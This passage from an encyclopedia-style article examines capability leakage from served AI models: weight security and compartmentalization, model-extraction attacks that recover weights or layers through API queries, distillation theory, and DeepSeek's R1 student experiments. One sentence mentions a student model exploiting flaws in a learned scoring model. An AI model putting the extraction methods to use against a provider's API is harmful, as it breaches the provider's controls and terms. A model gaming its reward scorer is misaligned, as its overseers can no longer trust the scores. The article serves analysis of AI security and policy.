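# Capability leakage through model outputs and distillation as a limit on compartmentalization

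## Weights, outputs and the argument that serving a model gives part of it away

Capability leakage is the gain in ability that outsiders get from the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) model without having the model itself. It arises because companies offer most of the strongest models as a service, keeping the model on their own computers while customers send it questions over the internet. A customer can save the answers and use them to train another model. AI researchers call this distillation, and they call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The technique is old and mostly uncontroversial, but it became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026). The more ability outsiders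 can gain from a powerful model's answers, the less securing the model itself does to keep that ability in few hands.

### What a provider keeps and what it sends out

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan for combining those numbers with an input. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The result is a file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put its likely size for a leading model at several terabytes. (Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

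Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements: computing power, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. By comparison, reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model for new purposes, and can both run and retrain it unobserved. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that developers are less able to monitor use and misuse when people run a model on their own machines than when they can reach it only through the developer's interface.

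Customers of a served model have query access, which is much less than having the weights. They send prompts through an API, the interface other programs use to reach the model. The provider's computers break the prompt into tokens, run it through the weights and compute a score for every token that could come next. They turn the scores into probabilities, pick one token, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Then they send back the text, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. OpenAI relied on this in an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, saying it gave outsiders access by API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled." That list doesn't mention the model's abilities, though "other sensitive information" could include them.

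Within a single company, weight compartmentalization tightens the provider's control by limiting the ability to copy the full weights to very few people. RAND observed that most staff never need to copy them, because they can use a model through interfaces that don't expose its weights. This protects against bribed engineers, planted employees and hackers who have taken over someone's account.

A government program could go further and divide the work among several organisations, called performers. If each performer holds only some of the weights, or carries out only one stage of the training, none can run or steal the complete model alone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), recommends a similar division of know-how inside companies. No single insider should be able to access a complete set of a developer's methods, and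 at the highest security level it proposes, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments.

A compartmentalized program still has to assemble the model before anyone can use it. Everyone who queries the assembled model, including a performer who holds a tenth of the weights and has an ordinary account, receives output that draws on every compartment's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a small version of this problem within companies, where a coding assistant with broad access to internal code may show compartmented material to staff who lack clearance for it.

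### Three different losses

Theft of weights, leakage of training methods and leakage of capability through outputs differ in what the outsider obtains and in what would have prevented it. Public debate often treats all three as one thing, "model theft".

A thief who copies the weights has the whole model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a deployable capability that requires no further research. The defense is to secure the file, and its size helps, because moving terabytes out of a network takes time and leaves traces.

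Training methods help an outsider build its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. A competitor that had obtained this technique before its publication could have improved all its own later models, though it would not have gained a model to run. The benefit depends on having the computing power, data and engineers to apply the method. Methods are also hard to guard, because one may fit into a sentence or two and an employee can remember it after leaving. According to Toner's testimony, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information on how the company develops its technology.

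A model's capabilities can leak through its outputs without a break-in. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, its account of an operation it stopped in 2026, OpenAI stresses that the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model and did not break its encryption or compromise a database. They can gain training material this way. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale and can only speed up or replace certain phases of building another one. The student model has its own weights, architecture and defects. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards, a risk that the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, lists among the reasons for legislation.

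The main American bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows how easily the three are confused. Its statement of purpose gives model weights and architectures as examples of the "model capabilities" that foreign entities acquire through "model extraction attacks". But its operative definition covers querying a model without authorisation, by evading controls, using false credentials or breaking the terms of service, in order to train or improve another model. Such querying does not ordinarily yield weights. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that this definition is too broad and relies too heavily on terms of service, which would let each company's contract determine what counts as an offence.

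A model's outputs can still reveal some of its weights and design. RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights includes both distillation and "model extraction", which means calculating the actual weights from a large number of answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models this way. The experts RAND consulted gave opinions on recovering the rest that ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that observers can also partly infer a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. Simply knowing that a new kind of model works can also help a competitor.

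### Narrow and broad distillation

The meaning of "distillation" has changed, which matters for what an outsider can do. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who trained a small model to imitate the predictions of a large group of models. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which argues that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, and that it is better to think of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a second model with quite different weights can have the same knowledge.

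Their method uses the teacher's full set of probabilities. A model that sorts inputs into classes computes a score z_i for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a "temperature", normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that very small probabilities become large enough to influence training. The student is trained on the same inputs to match the teacher's probabilities p_i at the same temperature. For each example, the gradient on the student's score for class i is (q_i − p_i) / T, where q_i is the student's probability for that class, so the student learns from every class, including the wrong ones. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, for which a good model assigns "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one many times higher than "carrot", information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't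 contain.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Every 3 was then removed from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, after one number was adjusted to correct its built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned about threes from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits. The experiment is small, and the size of the correction was chosen by its effect on the test itself, but it shows that a model's outputs can carry knowledge about things that don't appear in the inputs.

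An ordinary API returns the chosen tokens but not the probabilities behind them. Distillation in the technical sense needs those probabilities, so *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls it impossible against such models. Developers can still distill in the broad sense, by collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. The essay suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for this broader practice, which also includes using a strong model to clean up or filter existing text.

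Withholding probabilities reduces what an outsider can learn from each query but doesn't prevent distillation. With text alone, the student treats the token the teacher picked as if its probability were 1 and every other token's were 0, so each correction is cruder. But the teacher picks each token with probability p_i, so over many repetitions of the same prompt the corrections average out to q_i − p_i, the same as in the narrow method at a temperature of 1.

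Long answers make up for some of the difference because they include working as well as results. The most useful output for distillation is probably the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Providers often hide or summarise it. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation is the likely reason Google stopped showing Gemini's traces to users. The operators in OpenAI's 2026 case were trying to obtain hidden reasoning.

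Distillation is not improper in itself. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner notes, and academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models. OpenAI uses "adversarial distillation" to mean the same technique when its use is systematic and unauthorised.

### The argument in five steps

The argument against relying on guarded weights has the following steps, which rest on different kinds of evidence and are not equally well supported.

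1. **A model's outputs carry reusable information about how to do a task.** Theory can say what is learnable from queries in principle, and controlled experiments can test it, since the experimenter has both teacher and student and can compare them. The digit experiment is strong support where the student sees probabilities. For text alone, the evidence has to come from work on language models.

2. **Outsiders can collect enough of these outputs.** Here the evidence is observational: providers' account records and government intelligence. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. For scale, Interconnects reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an openly published model, fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens of the sort one could build from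 another model's answers. Volume alone does not settle what is "enough", however. The same essay warns that data from a given teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

3. **A student trained on the outputs gains much of the ability, at lower cost than independent development.** Experiments bear on this, as do developers' technical papers and comparisons of released models. It is the most disputed step. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor in Chinese progress. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular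 laboratory. Scale is good evidence that a company finds the outputs worth having. It is much weaker evidence of how far they improved its model.

4. **Providers cannot stop this while they serve the model widely.** Tests of defences bear on this step, along with what providers have seen of evasion. The difficulty is that a distiller's prompts can look like a customer's. Toner expects many of the possible countermeasures to flag legitimate use as well, and Interconnects judges full prevention almost impossible. "Stop" is a demanding word, though, and a defence that merely made collection slow and expensive would still weaken the argument.

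5. **Guarding the weights therefore does not by itself contain the capability.** The natural check is to look at strong models that developers served to few people or to nobody, and to see whether outsiders took longer to match them. Such cases are hard to read, because rivals also make progress of their own.

### How much leaks, and whether the student can pass the teacher

Serving a model gives part of it away, in a weak sense, as soon as anything useful leaks through its outputs. Whether this should change what a program does depends on how much leaks. If outsiders gain some of a capability, such as a better style of answering or competence in an area they had neglected, guarding the weights still protects most of what the developer has. If they gain much of it, guarding the weights delays them from getting the rest. If they could gain all of it, guarding the weights would protect little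 beyond the developer's own copy.

American officials have mostly claimed that distillation copies much, but not all, of a model's capability. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by Defense One (2026), states that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the same memorandum warns that these models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true, because a benchmark tests only a few abilities and a developer can target those.

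An average can also mislead in the other direction. Interconnects says the benefits of distillation are very uneven, with quite small amounts of data producing large gains in some areas. A company worried about its commercial lead may care about overall performance, but a program meant to contain one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, needs to know whether that ability is in the part that leaks. If it is, leaking much of the model's capability could be as bad as leaking all of it.

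Catching up with a provider through distillation is also easier than overtaking it. A student model that learns only from its teacher's answers cannot start training until the provider serves the teacher, so it begins behind. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good attempts at a task, is a further obstacle. Interconnects points out that the attempts have to come from the model being trained, and that generating them takes most of the compute. An outsider therefore cannot buy them through another company's API.

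A student model can outperform its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* cites work in which a student with the same architecture as its teacher performed better. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation within the company. Anthropic had full access to both models, so the case is weak evidence of what an outsider with an API account could do. But outsiders can choose among several teachers, an advantage absent from the Sonnet case. The US agencies allege that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model. A student of several teachers could beat each of them on average without surpassing any of them at what that teacher does best. To go further, its developers would need their own research and computing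 power.

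## What theory says can be learned from queries alone

An outsider with query access could try to make an exact copy of a model, with weights that compute the same function, or a functional copy, with different weights that give similar answers. There are firm theoretical results about exact copies of small models. Functional copies of large language models matter more for capability leakage, but the theoretical results about them are weaker and depend heavily on what the API returns.

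### Solving for the weights

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an email is spam. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds an offset b and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Anyone who sees p can recover w·x + b, which equals ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the offset b. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided the equations are independent.

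Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5. An outsider who knows none of these numbers queries the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the service returns probabilities of about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Undoing the conversion gives three equations:

b = 0.5,  w₁ + b = 2.5,  w₂ + b = −0.5

So w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1. Any three points would do, unless they lie on one line.

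The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so copying a model can cost much less than building it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their logistic regressions perfectly. They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 weights, for which the equations are no longer linear. About five queries per weight gave a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. When a service returned only a label without probabilities, copying models like these took up to 100 times as many queries.

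These methods do not scale to large language models, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Exact methods for neural networks typically change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output moves, but a language model's inputs are discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The methods also rely on a particular kind of simple network and can't handle attention and other components of language models. Large models would also require too many queries. At five queries per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would need 500 billion queries, even if someone could solve the resulting equations.

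Carlini and colleagues could recover only the last layer of OpenAI's models. That layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and h is much smaller than the number of tokens. In LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h patterns. With enough lists, an outsider can count the patterns to find h, which is the model's width, and can work out the last layer up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

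Extracting this layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two small OpenAI models. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers extracted only the width, which cost $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. The attack needed APIs that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and it was much cheaper when the APIs also returned some token probabilities. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

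An outsider gains little ability by recovering a model's last layer, which holds about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and 0.4% in the 65-billion-weight version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, and left open whether such attacks endanger developers more than distillation already does.

### What each answer reveals

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) adapts a test from cryptography to decide whether a student model is a functional copy of its teacher. A tester with limited queries and computing power receives answers from one of the two models and guesses which one wrote them. The student counts as a copy if no tester of a specified type beats chance by more than a small margin ε. In Hasan's trials, distillation roughly halved one tester's margin but did not eliminate it. This standard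 is stricter than capability leakage requires, because a student that formats its answers differently would fail the test but could still have the one skill the provider wanted to contain.

How quickly a student can approach its teacher depends on what comes back with each query. With text alone, the student needs many repetitions for its corrections to average out. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many. Their measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. For a single prompt and a vocabulary of V tokens, their worst-case results look like this (constant factors left out, with V = 100,000 in the last column):

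| What the teacher returns | Error after n queries | Queries for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | √(V / n) | 10 million |
| The sampled token and its probability | V / n | 1 million |
| The probability of every token | None | 1 |

Real students need far less data than the worst case implies. In the worst case, the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, whereas a language model often puts nearly all of its probability on one. Zhao and Zhu also treat every prompt as a separate problem, so nothing the student learns from one prompt helps with another.

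Many APIs have offered something in between, a list of scores for the K likeliest tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated what such a list leaves open. Imagine a vocabulary of ten tokens and an API that reveals the top two, with relative weights of 8 and 1. Each of the eight hidden tokens can weigh anything from 0 to 1, so together they may hold none of the probability or as much as 8/17, about 47%. In general the upper limit is

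U = (V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ))

where τ is the lowest revealed score and Z is the sum of exp(score) over the revealed tokens. For a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, U averaged 0.91 when K was 20. If the API returns true probabilities instead of relative scores, the outsider knows the hidden share exactly and lacks only its division among the tokens. That share averaged 0.18.

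Text reveals less about each token than scores do, but it can transfer more ability. Nie and colleagues gave a model extra training in school mathematics and tried to pass the improvement on to a student. Top-K scores on the problems transferred 12% of it, full scores 56% and the teacher's written solutions 96%. The scores covered only the teacher's predictions at points within the problem, while the solutions showed how it worked from there to an answer. Teacher and student started from the same small model, which probably made copying easier than it would be for an unrelated student. Still, the result shows that a bound on what an outsider can learn about the next token doesn't limit what the outsider's student can learn to do.

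### When efficient copying is provable

A student can't query the teacher with every possible prompt, so it has to infer most of the teacher's behaviour from a small part of it. This works only if the teacher's answers to different prompts are related. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that one kind of relation is enough.

A model's logit rank describes a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every pair of a continuation and a token that might follow it. Each cell holds the log probability the model gives that token after that beginning and continuation, minus the average log probability over all tokens. The model has logit rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The d weights for a beginning then summarise everything about it that affects what the model writes next.

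The theorem applies to models whose tables are close, on average, to a table of rank d. An algorithm can build an imitation of such a model with time and queries that grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The total variation distance between imitation and teacher is also at most a polynomial in these quantities and the table's distance from rank d. The algorithm chooses some beginnings as building blocks and some continuations as tests. It represents new texts as combinations of the blocks and checks its predictions against the teacher. If a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that revealed the failure to its tests and starts again. Because the space has d dimensions, this can happen only about d times at each position in the text, so the algorithm eventually stops.

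The theorem needs more access than an ordinary API gives. Each query has to return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, after any sequence the learner chooses. The guarantee fails if the learner sees only sampled text, because even models of rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. In this problem, the learner sees strings of bits, each labelled by whether a secret subset of its bits has an odd or even sum, and has to predict the labels even though some of the ones it has seen are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists for this. The argument shows only that some low-rank models are hard to learn from text, and doesn't establish whether real language models are among them.

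The measurements also fall short of the theorem's assumption. The theorem requires the error of a rank-d approximation to shrink like 1/d^C for some large constant C, but Golowich and colleagues found that it shrank like 1/d^0.1 in OLMo2-1b, an openly published model. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as large. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories, and it produced readable but odd text, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The result is best read as proof that efficient copying is possible in principle for a plausible class of models, but it gives no estimate of the resources needed to copy a leading model.

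This kind of copying can miss rare behaviour. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), notes that part of a model's rank may come from sequences so rare that no algorithm could find them. A copy could therefore match its teacher almost perfectly on ordinary text but lack an ability that only unusual prompts bring out. This gives a program guarding one dangerous skill only a little protection, because an outsider who wants that skill can ask about it directly.

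### Why small errors grow

A student trained on its teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher got into. When it later writes by itself, one bad token can put it in a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell for this problem. If the student departs from the teacher with probability ε at each step, measured along the teacher's own paths, it can make up to εT² more mistakes than the teacher over T steps.

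Alternatively, the student can make its own attempts while the teacher shows what it would have done at each step. If the student reaches an error rate of ε on its own attempts, the bound falls to uεT, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the loss is the number of disagreements with the teacher, u is at most 1.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes for a student trained only on the teacher's text and 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for one corrected on its own attempts. The larger figure is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same values. At T = 1,000, still short for a reasoning trace, the two bounds are 1,000 and 1, so the first allows a mistake at every step.

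Developers of language models call the second approach on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) gives compounding errors in long outputs as the reason for using it. An outsider who gets only text from the teacher's API doesn't receive these scores. They could send the student's unfinished answers to the teacher and ask for the next step, but they would need a new query for each point they wanted corrected.

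Even with full access, the teacher may give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites several findings of this kind. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the mismatch between student and teacher can build up over training, because each updated student writes the attempts for the next round. By contrast, Ross and Bagnell's setting assumed an expert worth imitating wherever the learner ended up.

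The εT² bound may also make copying from text look harder than it is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies students trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. It assumes that some setting of the student's weights would reproduce the teacher exactly, and that the student uses the same weights at every step. Under these assumptions, if the teacher's choices are not random, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to T, and correcting the student on its own attempts brings no general advantage. Language models usually choose tokens at random, and quadratic growth can still occur with such teachers unless mistakes are sufficiently recoverable. In simplified text-generation tests, length had little effect on the student's performance.

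Much of the disagreement therefore stems from different assumptions about whether the student can represent the teacher. A rival laboratory's model of similar size may come close to doing so, but a student a hundredth the size of the leading model it is distilled from probably doesn't.

### How teacher, student and data trade off

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what happens as student and teacher vary in size. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss L_S:

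L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results, with a typical error of 1% or less.

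The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or sees more data, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through L_T. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the factors in the middle, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, although in some of the experiments the student's was lower.

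Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or computing power, which rises with the size of the student. Given enough of either, ordinary training does at least as well. Distillation is also less efficient if the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, but an outsider avoids that expense because another company has already paid for the teacher. On this evidence, distillation gives the outsider a cheaper way to reach a given level of performance, and the saving disappears once it can afford enough ordinary training.

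The experiments gave every student the teacher's full probabilities on general English web text. An outsider who collects written solutions to hard problems gets less information about each token, but the text is much more useful, so the fitted constants don't apply to that case.

### What remains open for frontier models

No one has proved how many queries it takes, at a minimum, to copy a large language model's abilities. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on adding random noise to a model's scores, proves how many repeated queries an outsider needs to recover the clean scores for one input. It states that a lower bound for extraction as a whole remains an open problem, because a student model combines what it learns from many different inputs. A provider therefore cannot prove that a given query limit prevents copying.

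Total variation and cross-entropy are also averages over a great deal of text, so, like average performance, they can obscure a difference in a single skill. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the student that recovered 56% of the teacher's mathematical improvement had closed 99% of the measured gap between its predictions and the teacher's on general text. No known formula converts how closely two models' predictions match into a score on a mathematics test.

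Most of the theorems about learning from queries assume a student with no prior knowledge. In practice, outsiders start with a capable model already trained on much of the internet, and may need the teacher only to bring out or organise what that model has partly learned. Nie and colleagues used just 2,000 written solutions. How much an unrelated student could learn from so few examples from a frontier teacher depends on what the student has already learned, and none of these theorems includes a term for that.

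## Experiments in training a student on a teacher's outputs

Unlike those theorems, experiments account for what the student already knows, because researchers train an existing model on a teacher's answers and compare its test scores before and after. Since 2025, such experiments have produced large gains in mathematics and programming.

### From prompts to a trained student

DeepSeek has described the procedure in unusual detail. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller student models trained on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company built the teacher. A supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), covers the students. Although DeepSeek had R1's weights, it trained the students only on text, so an outsider who could see R1's full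 reasoning could have trained them the same way.

A distiller begins by choosing prompts that exercise the abilities it wants the student to learn. It can take them from textbooks, competitions and public websites, or have a model write more. Problems with known answers are especially useful because a program can check the teacher's answers.

Next, the distiller sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and any reasoning traces the teacher shows, and filters them. DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had V3, one of its earlier models, compare it with the known answer and judge whether it was correct. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the steps of building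 such a data set.

The distiller then fine-tunes the student. For each prompt, training raises the probability the student gives to each token of the saved answer in turn. Training repeatedly on a small collection is a poor substitute for collecting more. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), students that went through the same teacher data about twelve times got worse at answering one set of questions. With nine times as much distinct data and the same total amount of training, they improved. On two other sets, students trained on the more varied data still got worse, but by less. These were small runs of about 200,000 tokens, but they suggest that a distiller gains from sending many different prompts.

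Finally, the developer can continue with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its six students to show what distillation could do alone, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially.

### Teachers as graders and problem setters

A teacher can help even if the student never copies its answers. DeepSeek used V3 to check answers against known solutions and to judge which of two answers to the same prompt was better. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled to prevent bias towards whichever answer came first. DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear difference and used 66,000 of them to train a separate model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness.

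Models can also help to set problems. DeepSeek had V2.5, an older model than V3, write small programs that generate test inputs for coding tasks, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions time out. A developer can use tests like these to mark any number of attempts automatically.

A student can also be trained on agent transcripts, which record the commands a model gave its tools, the results, and what the model did next. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists tool-use sequences, error corrections and feedback on proposed solutions among the outputs that a distiller can collect. A transcript is useful partly because it shows how the teacher recovered from a failed step, which a finished answer usually leaves out.

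V2.5 and V3 belonged to DeepSeek, so nothing leaked. But an outsider could use another company's model as a grader in the same way, and a grade may be only a few tokens long. The volume of text taken from a provider can therefore understate how much that text helped.

DeepSeek found that a model could reliably grade short, well-defined answers against a known solution, but that this worked less well for open-ended writing. A student trained for too long on learned preference scores also began to exploit flaws in the scoring, so DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

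### Early imitation copied style better than ability

In 2023 there was good reason to doubt that training on a commercial model's answers achieved much. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

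On tests with right and wrong answers, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from. This was true for general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and training on more conversations didn't help. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers. When asked about two methods in machine learning, for example, the best student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

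Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate roughly 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, and a student trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on it. They concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and more varied data set or a stronger starting model, and they thought developers of open models would do better to improve the starting models.

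DeepSeek trained R1's students on more than 4 billion tokens, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had used at most 150 million. DeepSeek also began with newer, more capable models. It trained them on reasoning traces, which show the working behind a checked answer, rather than chat replies, which mostly give only conclusions. Because all three things changed at once, comparing the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

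### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek's data set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 samples were reasoning problems answered by an unfinished version of R1. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused some of them from V3's training data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by a research group that tracks AI development, rounds the total to 4 billion and stresses how small it is.

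That figure counts only the answers DeepSeek kept, and an outsider would also have to pay for the ones that failed the checks. DeepSeek describes training the students by ordinary fine-tuning on text, and its account of its own work is more authoritative than a note from Epoch AI stating that the students had access to R1's full probabilities. Such access would make the experiment a poor guide to what an API customer could do.

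DeepSeek trained four students from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
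| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The best AIME score among the students was about seven points below the teacher's. Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning before answering and scored 9.3%. However, that student scored 33.8% on the science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%, so good results in competition mathematics didn't make this very small model knowledgeable.

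The training data explain much of this pattern. Mathematics and code made up about three quarters of the samples and, because their solutions were long, about 92% of the tokens. In effect, DeepSeek did narrow imitation on a very large scale. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Gudibande and colleagues, who also found that students improved on tasks their training data covered well.

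DeepSeek also tested whether a student could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. This version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one, and did worse on every other test DeepSeek reported. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, but an outsider using another company's model doesn't pay that cost.

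*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports that the open project OpenThoughts trained a 32-billion-weight model on public reasoning data, and that the model matched DeepSeek's student of the same size on standard reasoning tests. Reaching these scores evidently doesn't depend on skills that only DeepSeek has.

### Traces from commercial models

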